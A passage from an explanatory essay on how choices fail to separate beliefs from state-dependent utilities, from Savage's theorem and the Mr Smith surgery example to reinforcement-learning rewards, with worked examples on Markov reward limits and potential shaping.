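If state shifts do not affect the ranking, a consistent rule that respects dominance and ignores labels must instead use equal weights. Maskin credits this result to the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an axiomatic study of such rules. So a designer who has no probabilities and accepts the other conditions largely determines the rule by deciding which comparisons are meaningful. On the health assistant's original table, leximin and equal weighting both rank hospital first. If 200 is added to every outcome in the serious state, leximin ranks rest first, while equal weighting still ranks hospital first.

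The prevention example has a counterpart in policies that affect who will exist. The options can then contain different numbers of people, so a constant added to everyone's welfare no longer cancels when we compare totals. Whether an extra life improves the total depends on that life's level of welfare.

### Where the parallel breaks down

We can't count states without first deciding how finely to divide them, and under equal weights that decision can change which option wins. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers one option that pays 8 and 2 in two states and another that pays 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option wins with an average of 5 against 4. If we split the second state into two with identical payoffs, the first option loses with an average of 4 against 5. The health assistant has the same problem. With one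 serious state and one harmless one, equal weights favour hospital. If a designer lists 21 harmless illnesses separately, hospital totals −105 against −100 for rest, so the assistant recommends rest.

Maskin's condition on duplicate states requires that splitting a state into duplicates never affect the choice. This is reasonable for a chooser who knows nothing about the states. It would be unacceptable if applied to people instead of states, because a thousand people with identical welfare under every policy would count as one.

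Gustafsson shows that the problem also affects rules that don't weight states equally. No rule can ignore how states are split and also respect dominance, treat interchangeable states alike, rank transitively and keep its ranking of two options when a third appears. Maximin, for example, ignores splits but violates dominance, because it ranks an action that yields 1 and 2 equal to one that yields 1 and 1. Expected utility avoids the problem by using probabilities, since splitting a state also divides its probability, so the 21 harmless illnesses would share the original 96%.

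States may also have no payoffs in common, as when every payoff a firm can earn in a recession is lower than any it can earn in a boom. Milnor's symmetry condition, which allows the labels of states to be swapped, then has no effect, because no payoff from one state could occur in the other. Puppe and Schlag show that his conditions no longer single out maximin in this case, because they are also satisfied by a rule that ranks actions by their worst payoff in the good states alone. If the serious state's payoffs in the health assistant's table were 200 lower and no other payoffs were possible, maximin would depend only on the serious column and select hospital, while the rival rule would depend only on the harmless column and select rest. Minimax regret loses its justification in the same way, even though it compares only differences. Some overlap in payoffs, for example from an outside option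 or insurance, restores the usual results for both rules.

There is also a moral difference between people and states. All the people in a welfare table exist together, and one who does badly so that others can do well may have a complaint, whereas only one of the states in a payoff table occurs. Fairness is a reason to weight people equally, but states should be weighted by how likely the evidence suggests they are.

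### Are such comparisons meaningless?

In 1935 the economist Lionel Robbins dismissed comparisons of welfare between people as meaningless, and Arrow's framework did not use them. A critic could also call comparisons of welfare between states meaningless, because no choice between hospital and rest depends on whether a treated serious illness is worse than a harmless one.

Robbins's charge is hard to reconcile with ordinary judgement. Sen pointed out that we can easily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he developed a range of assumptions between no comparability and full comparability. One of his methods ranks two options only when every admissible way of scaling people's welfare gives the same answer. Suppose doctors agree only that the right advice matters between 10 and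 50 times as much when the illness is serious as when it isn't. At a 10% risk of serious illness, hospital is better for any ratio above 9, so it is better across the whole range. At a 1% risk, hospital is better only for ratios above 99, so rest is better across the whole range. At 4%, the critical ratio is 24, which falls inside the range, so the method gives no ranking.

Roberts distinguishes comparisons that have no meaning from those for which we lack information. When only the information is missing, it makes sense to estimate it, for instance from income or health. He grants that "A is three times as well off as B" is harder to understand than "A is better off than B". *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that a positivist test of meaning, which it traces to Paul Samuelson, left economists without an accepted language for anything richer than revealed preferences.

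The objection is also weaker against comparisons across states than against comparisons across people. It rests largely on the difficulty of comparing experiences in two different minds, whereas one patient can remember both a serious illness and a harmless one. Those memories help only if the patient judges both illnesses by the same standards.

The fact that a rule doesn't use a comparison is poor evidence that the comparison is meaningless. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, repeats a warning to this effect from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Someone can believe that levels of welfare are comparable and still hold that they are morally irrelevant. Nebel adds that the usual framework cannot distinguish a real change in welfare from a change in the scale used to measure it. Adding 200 to the serious column might record a new drug that makes serious illness much easier to bear, or it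 might only move the zero point. Maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice between hospital and rest in both cases. But only the new drug would be a good reason to spend less on prevention.

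## Why choices alone do not reveal how states compare

A developer who had lost the health assistant's table could not fully recover it from the assistant's advice. The advice contains some information, since a large enough change in the payoffs or probabilities would alter it. But choices depend only on the products of payoffs and probabilities, so the advice doesn't reveal the two separately. If the assistant sends more patients to hospital than a doctor would, it may be overestimating the risk of serious illness, or it may be treating a missed case as a worse mistake than the doctor does.

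### Likely or important?

Suppose the assistant uses probabilities p(s) and payoffs u(a, s). Take any other probabilities q(s) that are above zero in every state, and define new payoffs v(a, s) = p(s)u(a, s)/q(s). Then:

q(s)v(a, s) = p(s)u(a, s) for every action a and every state s

Every action keeps the same expected utility, so the choices stay the same too. The following alternative to the health assistant's table puts the risk of serious illness at 50% instead of 4%.

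| | Illness is serious | Illness is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 4% | 96% |
| Original cost of the wrong advice | 100 | 5 |
| Rival probability | 50% | 50% |
| Rival cost of the wrong advice | 8 | 9.6 |
| Probability × cost, in both versions | 4 | 4.8 |

Rest is the recommended choice under both versions. The original makes missing a serious illness 20 times as bad as a needless hospital trip, while the rival makes it slightly less bad than the trip.

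The assistant's response to new evidence doesn't distinguish the two versions either. Suppose the patient reports a symptom that is three times as common in serious illness. The probability of serious illness rises from 4% to 11% in the original version and from 50% to 75% in the rival. In both versions, the expected loss from advising rest is then 2.5 times that from advising hospital, so the assistant switches to advising hospital in both.

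The difference matters when someone reuses the payoffs with other probabilities. If a developer combined the rival payoffs with accurate medical data, the assistant would advise rest until the risk of serious illness passed 55%, rather than 4.8%. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, makes the same distinction for people. An economist who only wants to predict more choices of the same kind can use any of the equivalent versions, but needs the right one to predict choices in a new setting.

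Public policy can also depend on whether people's choices reflect their tastes or their beliefs. *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* (Mononen) gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should get them redesigned. If people think that only reckless drivers crash, it should run an information campaign.

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that choices reveal little about beliefs. An observer could assign the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and explain any differences in their behaviour by their utilities. Choices can't even show whether a person gives a state zero probability, because someone who thinks a state is impossible bets the same way as someone who wouldn't care which prize they got in it. Choices do reveal how outcomes compare within each state that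 affects those choices, including which of two improvements is larger. But they don't determine the state scale k(s), because a change in the probabilities can offset a change in k(s). They also don't determine the state shift b(s), even if the probabilities are known.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) analyses how to estimate a language model's beliefs and utilities from its choices, which is a related problem. Choices under uncertainty reveal each option's expected utility, up to a constant for each menu, but many beliefs can produce the same expected utility. For example, if three consequences have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, an option's expected utility is 0.5 whether the model is certain of the middle one or expects one of the other two with equal probability. Whether a larger set of choices would determine the beliefs depends on the experiment's design.

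### Why a constant ranking is not a constant value

Savage's theorem nevertheless produces a single probability for each event. It relies on *constant acts*, which give the same consequence in every state, such as $50 whatever happens. Under his third postulate, a person who prefers one constant act to another must also prefer its consequence given any event that can affect their choices. Under his fourth, which of two events a person would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than if it is sunny, Savage can then infer that they think rain is more likely.

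In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler version in which each consequence is a lottery with known odds. Their state-independence axiom requires a person to rank these lotteries in the same way in every state that matters to their choices. Because rankings of lotteries determine a cardinal scale, the utility of a prize x in state s must then have the form

u(x, s) = k(s) · u(x) + b(s), with k(s) above zero.

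The axiom does not require k(s) to be the same in every state. A person can prefer $100 to $50 in every state and still care twice as much about the extra $50 in one state as in another. This is an example of *state-dependent utility*, where the value of a prize can depend on the state.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) develops an example from a letter Aumann sent to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith is a surgeon, and she wants his expert opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. If she lives, $x has a utility of x for him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change that utility.

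| If his wife dies, Mr Smith… | Utility of $x if she dies | What happens to Savage's method |
|---|---|---|
| becomes cautious | √x | The event he prefers to bet on changes with the stakes, which violates the fourth postulate |
| renounces worldly goods | −x | He prefers less money, which violates the third postulate |
| no longer cares about anything | The same for every x | All the postulates hold, but his bets imply that she cannot die |
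| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | All the postulates hold, but his bets imply a 1/3 chance that she dies |

In the last two cases, Mr Smith thinks that she has an even chance. When failure would make him enjoy everything half as much, a dollar bet on success is worth 0.5 × 1 to him and a dollar bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 0.5. Savage's method assumes that money has the same value in both states, so it attributes the whole 2 to 1 ratio to belief. His wife would be told that he puts the chance of success at 67%, when he believes it is 50%.

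Paying Mr Smith for an accurate forecast wouldn't help. Experimenters often use a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts more money the further a person's stated probability is from what happens. Tsakas shows that even someone who is neutral about risk should misreport under this rule if money is worth more to them in one state than in another. Mr Smith would again do best by saying 2/3. The amount he would pay for a bet is just as ambiguous.

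### Dollars and yen

Assuming that money has the same value in every state can give two different answers, even when no sick relative is involved. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld published an example of this in 1990. The states are three possible exchange rates. A person can convert money freely at whichever rate turns out to be true, and is indifferent between winning $1 in the first state only, in the second only or in the third only.

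| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Probability if a dollar has constant value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability if a yen has constant value | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

If a dollar is worth the same in every state, the person must think the three states equally likely. But the three prizes are also worth 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same in every state, then 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they must be the ones in the bottom row.

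Both accounts fit all the person's preferences. If a bet pays y₁, y₂ and y₃ yen in the three states, its expected value in dollars is (y₁/100 + y₂/125 + y₃/150)/3. Its expected value in yen, using the bottom row, is always about 121.6 times as much, so both calculations rank all bets the same way. The person also prefers more money to less in every state, whichever currency is used, so the state-independence axiom holds for both. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only after someone has chosen which prizes to treat as constant.

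A dollar and a yen can't both have a constant value when the exchange rate varies, and possibly neither does. Someone who buys mainly imported food, for example, might value both differently at each exchange rate. More data on the person's bets would not help the observer determine which currency, if either, has a constant value.

### Savage's reply

Savage anticipated part of the problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he describes a person going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. The person would rather have the suit if the picnic is near water, and the racket otherwise. If owning the item counts as the consequence, this ranking changes with the state, which violates the third postulate. Savage replied that buying the item is an act, and that the real consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a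 useless racket while everyone else swims. If a consequence is described fully enough, it should be equally good in any state where it occurs.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane objected that one cannot tell from preferences when a description has reached that point. Someone has to decide that the swim, the dollar or the yen has a constant value, and in the currency example the same preferences fit different decisions. They called state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts" (quoted in Baccelli).

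Redescribing consequences to include the state also creates impossible acts. A constant act gives the same consequence in every state, so if that consequence is "$50 and the operation has succeeded", the act delivers a successful operation even in states where the operation fails. Baccelli adds that attaching the state to every consequence rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely use state-dependent utility to describe how illness changes the value of money. Tsakas reports that Savage conceded in his correspondence with Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

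### Asking about states and prizes together

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking for more than bets. In Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, the person also ranks lotteries over *state–prize pairs*, such as "she lives and he has $50". Like the standard gambles used in medicine, these lotteries come with stated odds, so the person's own beliefs about the state should not matter. For the Mr Smith who would enjoy everything half as much, the method works as follows:

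1. He ranks ordinary bets. He is indifferent between $50 if the operation succeeds and $100 if it fails, with nothing otherwise.
2. The interviewer asks him to set his medical opinion aside and imagine that success and failure each have a 50% chance. He is still indifferent between the two payments, which shows that $50 with his wife alive adds as much utility as $100 without her.
3. The interviewer compares the answers. The payments tie at even odds, and they also tie at his own odds, so his own odds must be even.

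A man who valued money equally in both states but thought success twice as likely as failure would place the same bets in step 1. In step 2 he would prefer the $100.

The method's consistency axiom requires the person to rank prizes within each state the same way in both steps. The person must also compare lotteries with different odds for the states. Karni and Schmeidler's example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. The fan can easily say which is better if there is a 15% chance of rain. But the fan must also compare being in the stadium in the rain with being at home in sunshine, a level comparison that choosing where to watch the game does not require.

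In 1983 Karni and Schmeidler, with the economist Karl Vind, published a less demanding version in which the odds of each state are the same for both options. Baccelli reports a later proof that this version cannot identify beliefs uniquely. When both options have the same odds, the person's answers again depend only on products of probability and utility, and the interviewer has to trust that the person adopted the stated odds. When the odds differ between options, the person's responses to those differences supply the missing information. The utilities are then unique up to one shift and one scale shared by all states, so both utility levels and utility differences can be compared across states.

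If Mr Smith would care about nothing after his wife's death, the lotteries can reveal this, but no bet can show how likely he thinks her death is. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves a more general version of the theorem, which therefore guarantees unique probabilities only among the states in which the person prefers some prizes to others.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a similar method in their 1990 paper. It uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment, such as spinning a wheel with known odds, determines both the prize and the state. In the currency example, the person would have to imagine that the wheel sets the exchange rate. One wheel might give an even chance of "100 yen to the dollar, and you win ¥1,000" or "150 yen to the dollar, and you win nothing". Another would have the same odds but pay the ¥1,000 at 150 yen to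 the dollar and nothing at 100. Someone who treats yen as constant would be indifferent between the wheels, and someone who treats dollars as constant would choose the first, where ¥1,000 is worth $10 instead of $6.67.

### Choices that affect the state

Both of these methods rely on imagined choices. The economist Jacques Drèze looked for real choices that could serve the same purpose by studying people who can influence which state occurs. One of his examples is an archer betting on his own shots. If a bet pays $100 for a miss and nothing for a hit, he may miss on purpose, which makes the bet a poor measure of his confidence. But his aim is also a choice, and it reveals which state he prefers. Suppose he tries to hit the target when a hit and a miss both pay $100, but stops caring where the arrow goes when the payment for a miss rises to $130. Then a miss with $130 is as good to him as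 a hit with $100. Similarly, a patient's decision about the health assistant's preventive treatment reveals the level comparison that the choice between hospital and rest left open.

This approach doesn't require anyone to imagine anything impossible, but the person must have some control over the state, and Mr Smith has none over the operation. The person may also dislike the effort itself. An archer who hates shooting badly may aim at the target for that reason, whatever he thinks of the two results. Baccelli shows that if an act can change both the probabilities and the utilities, the two effects may cancel out, leaving behaviour that looks like ordinary expected utility maximisation. Mononen argues that Drèze's identification theorems are incorrect as stated.

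In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery if money has the same value to her in both states, but an 82% chance if it is worth twice as much when he is well enough to enjoy it with her. To distinguish such cases, Tsakas's method uses a second uncertain fact, called a *proxy*, that the person has no reason to care about once the state is known.

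Now suppose that he enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. She is asked two questions: if he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug, and if he doesn't, how likely is it then? A bet on the first question pays only if he recovers, so it never compares money across the two states. Say that she answers 80% and 40%. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50%, so if r is her probability of recovery:

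0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.25

Recovery without the drug then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, her estimate of his chances before the trial. Once her beliefs are known, her insurance choices would show how much more an extra dollar is worth to her in one state than in the other. They would still not show how much better off she is if he recovers, because adding a constant to her utility in that state changes none of her bets.

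The method assumes that, once she knows the outcome, she doesn't care whether her husband took the drug. This replaces the assumption that she doesn't care about his health, and it is much easier to believe, though it would fail if the drug had side effects. The method also requires that she believe the trial's stated odds and expect the drug to make a difference.

### People who do not rely on one set of probabilities

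All of this applies to people who maximise expected utility. Choices made under other decision rules can reveal more, because if a rule doesn't use probabilities, they can't be adjusted to offset a change in a state's utility scale. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give the example of the minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst loss. Option a loses 0.5 units of a currency in the first state and 2 in the second, while option b loses 1 in both, so minimax picks b. Suppose a unit of a second currency is worth half a unit of the first currency in the first state and 2 units in the second. Measured in the second currency, a loses 1 in both states, while b loses 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so minimax picks a. The choice therefore shows which currency the person uses to measure losses.

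Mononen extends this idea to people who consider a range of probabilities. At the extreme, a person buying health insurance considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 and judges each policy by the outcome in its worse state. If they buy cover that leaves them with $140,000 when injured and $80,000 when healthy, those two outcomes must be equally good to them, so the purchase reveals a level comparison between the two states.

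The result also holds for narrower ranges. To construct a rival account of someone's choices, we multiply the probabilities of injury and health by factors x and y, and divide the utilities by the same factors. The new probabilities must still add up to 1. If the person uses only the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, many factors work, such as x = 1.5 and y = 0.5. But if the person considers both (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), we need

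0.4x + 0.6y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 1,

and the only solution is x = y = 1. With more states, the person has to be uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of them, a condition Mononen calls *full-dimensional uncertainty*. In models where the person goes by the worst case in the range, choices then reveal both level and difference comparisons. In a broader class, which also gives each set of probabilities its own penalty, choices reveal only difference comparisons, because a constant can move between the penalty and the utility without changing any choice.

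Identification fails under expected utility, which Mononen describes as a knife-edge case. That is mathematically fair, since a single set of probabilities is a very special kind of range. But a system trained to maximise expected return falls under this case, so the result is little help in recovering its reward function from its behaviour. Even for people, the observer must first establish that they follow one of the rules in Mononen's class. If a person is sure of an event's probability, their choices again do not reveal the comparison between that event and its opposite.

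### Do impossible choices count as evidence?

Many economists accept only choices as evidence of preferences, but the state–prize lotteries involve preferences that choices cannot reveal. Mr Smith can choose between bets given what he believes about the operation, but he can never choose between "she has certainly lived, and I have nothing" and "she has certainly died, and I have $100". Baccelli calls such comparisons impossible choices, and the objection is that a stated preference between the two options has no observable meaning.

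Karni and Schmeidler reply that people make similar choices when their own actions affect the odds. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land accepts a slower journey for a better chance of survival. They add that Savage's constant acts are sometimes just as hard to imagine. This is a good reply to someone who accepts Savage's method but rejects theirs, since a swim at a picnic with no water is as unavailable as Mr Smith's alternatives, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects both methods.

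*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) suggests another real choice across states. A government can afford to introduce a policy in only one of two cities with different populations, so it has to compare the policy's results in the two populations. The paper proves that a full ranking of such policy–population pairs would determine a unique utility function, apart from its zero and unit. However, both cities will exist whichever one gets the money, so the choice shows where the government thinks the policy would do more good, which is a difference comparison, rather than which city would be better off overall.

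Baccelli argues that no method based only on choices can fully separate beliefs from utilities when people have no influence over the state. Someone who relies only on choices can still use the products p(s)u(a, s), which are enough to predict further bets. But they can't justify dividing those products so that money has the same value in every state, since the choices support that division no better than the others. A developer who wants to use the utilities with new probabilities therefore needs information beyond choices to separate them from the original probabilities.

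Answers about impossible choices are weaker evidence than bets with money at stake, because people may imagine the situation badly and lose nothing by answering carelessly. Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom detects only some of these errors, because it tests rankings within each state, and a person can get those right while misjudging how the states compare. Choices that affect which state occurs provide a better check where they exist. Suppose a patient says that a treated serious illness is 200 points worse than a harmless one, but turns down prevention that would be worthwhile if the difference were anything over 50 points. Either the answer is wrong or the patient doubts that the prevention works.

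## Rewards added up over time

A patient deciding whether to have preventive treatment makes one choice that affects which state occurs. A system trained by reinforcement learning makes such a choice at almost every step, because each action helps determine the next state. Training adds up the rewards over time, so how two states compare depends on their immediate rewards and on everything that can follow from each.

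### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries whose prizes are *histories*, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. The preferences must cover every conceivable history, including those that no real environment would produce, and satisfy five axioms.

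Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions: completeness, transitivity (no circular preferences), independence and continuity. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference is still a judgement, like being equally happy with an apple or a banana. The axiom rules out having no judgement at all, as someone might when asked to weigh justice against mercy. (Some versions of utility theory drop it.)

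Under the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms give every history a utility. We could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom is needed for a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

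The fifth axiom mentions differences in value, yet preferences only say which of two things is better. Bowling and colleagues close this gap with lotteries. Suppose A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. In terms of utilities, this means

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Moving the subtracted terms to the opposite sides gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides turns each side into the expected utility of a coin toss. The person is therefore indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. We can check this without assigning a number to any outcome. If the first difference is α times the second, the same algebra gives A and B a probability of 1/(1 + α), and D and C a probability of α/(1 + α).

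For example, let the step be an hour in traffic with γ = 0.9, followed by either a delivery or an empty trip. The probabilities are then 1/1.9, or 52.6%, and 0.9/1.9, or 47.4%. A person who satisfies the axiom is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 52.6% chance of traffic and then a delivery, and otherwise an empty trip with no traffic
- a 52.6% chance of traffic and then an empty trip, and otherwise a delivery with no traffic

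If a delivery is worth 10, an empty trip 0 and the traffic −1, both lotteries are worth about 4.2. With γ = 1, the two probabilities are equal, and the person doesn't mind which trip the traffic delays.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r(t) and discount factors γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that a step t followed by a history h has the utility

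u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

One direction of the proof takes a few lines. Let the empty history, in which nothing happens, have utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. By the fifth axiom, u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Setting A to h and B to the empty history gives the formula. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

These rewards are unique except for their unit. The zero is fixed because a step has a positive reward exactly when the person would rather have that step than nothing. Preferences also determine the discount. If taking a step once is worth 10 and taking it twice in a row is worth 19, its discount factor is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9.

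*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a simpler condition, *memorylessness*, under which the past never affects how a person ranks possible futures. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier, possibly above 1, on everything that comes later. Bowling and colleagues proved that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom without the upper limit on γ. A stronger condition, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so utility is the sum of the rewards. If only the first and last states matter, utility is a number for the last state minus a number for the first.

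The multipliers act like state scales. If an hour in traffic has a multiplier of 0.9 and an hour at the depot has 0.45, any later improvement counts twice as much after the traffic as after the depot. Developers usually train with one fixed discount factor, γ, which makes such improvements count equally. Choosing a fixed γ is also a difference comparison, though few developers would think of it that way.

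### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a system on a grid that should "always move the same direction", whichever direction that is. A smaller version has a van that passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the discounted rewards at the second. Whatever the four numbers are,

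(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂).

The two good routes have the same combined score as the two bad ones, so they cannot both score higher than both bad routes. This happens because the better second turn depends on the first turn, but the reward for the second turn ignores the first. Adding the first turn to the state description solves the problem, since the designer can then reward a second turn that matches it.

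Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies the best. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three broader classes of goals. The first combines several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for punctuality. A single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. It therefore cannot give safety strict priority or, except in special cases, rank policies by their worst score. The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist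 John Harsanyi, which shows that group preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

The second class involves risk aversion, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less. Changing the step rewards cannot do the same in general, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the system has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank every conceivable endless trajectory in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a shift and a scale.

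Goals in the third class concern what a system *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. No ordinary reward function expresses such a goal in every environment. A designer with a complete map could penalise every state from which the system can't return, but the same rewards would be wrong on another map.

Limits on average risk can conflict with a different axiom, independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed in equal proportion with a third. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest expected earnings with at most 2 expected accidents per million trips. Fast driving earns 10 with 3 accidents, careful driving earns 4 with 1, and staying parked earns 0 with none. The firm prefers careful driving because fast driving exceeds the limit. If each is mixed with an even chance of staying parked, the fast mixture earns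 5 with 1.5 accidents and the careful one earns 2 with 0.5. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the fast mixture, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward hypothesis does not hold for some constrained goals.

Whether that counts against the hypothesis or the goal depends on the case. The firm's rule lets a parked taxi offset a dangerous one. A firm that objects to this could instead set a fixed penalty for each accident, which a reward function can express. A regulator may want a limit rather than a penalty. There are other ways to state objectives, but Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise.

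These negative results also depend on a strict standard. Skalse and Abate require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because training often stops at a policy that isn't the best. If only the best policy matters, and it always takes one particular action in each state, rewarding that action is enough.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

When a suitable reward function exists, it is rarely the only one. For example, a delivery van might have three states: at the depot, on the road and finished. At the depot, it can drive out, with a reward of −5, or close for the day, with a reward of 0. On the road, it can deliver a parcel and finish, with a reward of 10, or return to the depot, with a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

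The *optimal action value* Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Delivering has a value of 10. Driving out has a value of −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, which is more than the value of closing, so the van should drive out and deliver.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change the rewards without changing the best behaviour. In *potential shaping*, the designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

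[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each γΦ(s₁) cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every trajectory that starts in s therefore loses the same amount:

new Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The ranking of actions within each state stays the same. Here is the van with Φ = 20 on the road and 0 elsewhere:

| State and action | Original reward | Original action value | Shaped reward | Shaped action value |
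|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot: drive out | −5 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Depot: close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road: deliver | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Road: turn back | 0 | 3.6 | −20 | −16.4 |

The van still drives out and delivers, although delivering a parcel now scores −10. Before shaping, being on the road scored 10 and being at the depot scored 4. After shaping, the road scores −10 and the depot still scores 4, so the road is now worse, and a different Φ could produce any other pair of numbers. But delivering still scores 6.4 more than turning back, and driving out still scores 4 more than closing. Potential shaping is a state shift that adds b(s) = −Φ(s) to the action values, so it changes level comparisons and preserves difference comparisons.

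Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent. For the van, those preferences depend on the whole table, so a reward of −10 for a delivery does not by itself mean that deliveries are discouraged.

### Why the shift does not change the choice

The health assistant's preventive treatment seems to contradict this. Making serious illness 200 points worse changed the best choice in that example, because the treatment affected the chance of illness. Driving out also affects the van's next state, but making the road 20 points worse changed nothing.

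Potential shaping differs because it offsets the lower road rewards in advance. The van gains 0.9 × 20 = 18 when it reaches the road and loses 20 when it leaves. From the depot, that loss is one step later, so it is discounted to 18 and cancels the gain. If the designer subtracted 20 from both road rewards without adding the 18, driving out would be worth −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14, and the van would close for the day. The change to the health assistant's table had the same effect because it lowered the rewards for illness without adding any reward to the choice that led to it.

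Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the task never ends, because this is equivalent to potential shaping with the same Φ in every state, but it can change behaviour if the task can end. Suppose the designer adds 5 to each of the van's four rewards. Delivering now scores 15, turning back scores 5 and driving out scores 0. From the road, shuttling to the depot and back forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26, which is more than the 15 for delivering, so the van never delivers. The constant makes every step more attractive relative to being finished, and this affects behaviour because the van controls when it finishes.

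### What the evidence leaves open

Potential shaping is also consistent with the uniqueness result for the reward hypothesis, because the two results assume different evidence. Under the uniqueness result, preferences fix the rewards apart from their unit, which would seem to rule out adding Φ. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. The first row of the table comes from Bowling and colleagues and the others from Skalse and colleagues.

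| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Preferences between lotteries over all finite histories | The scale |
| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories in one environment | The scale, potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for steps that can never occur |
| A policy with a known kind and amount of randomness, in one environment | Any potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among the states it may lead to |
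| All optimal policies in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |

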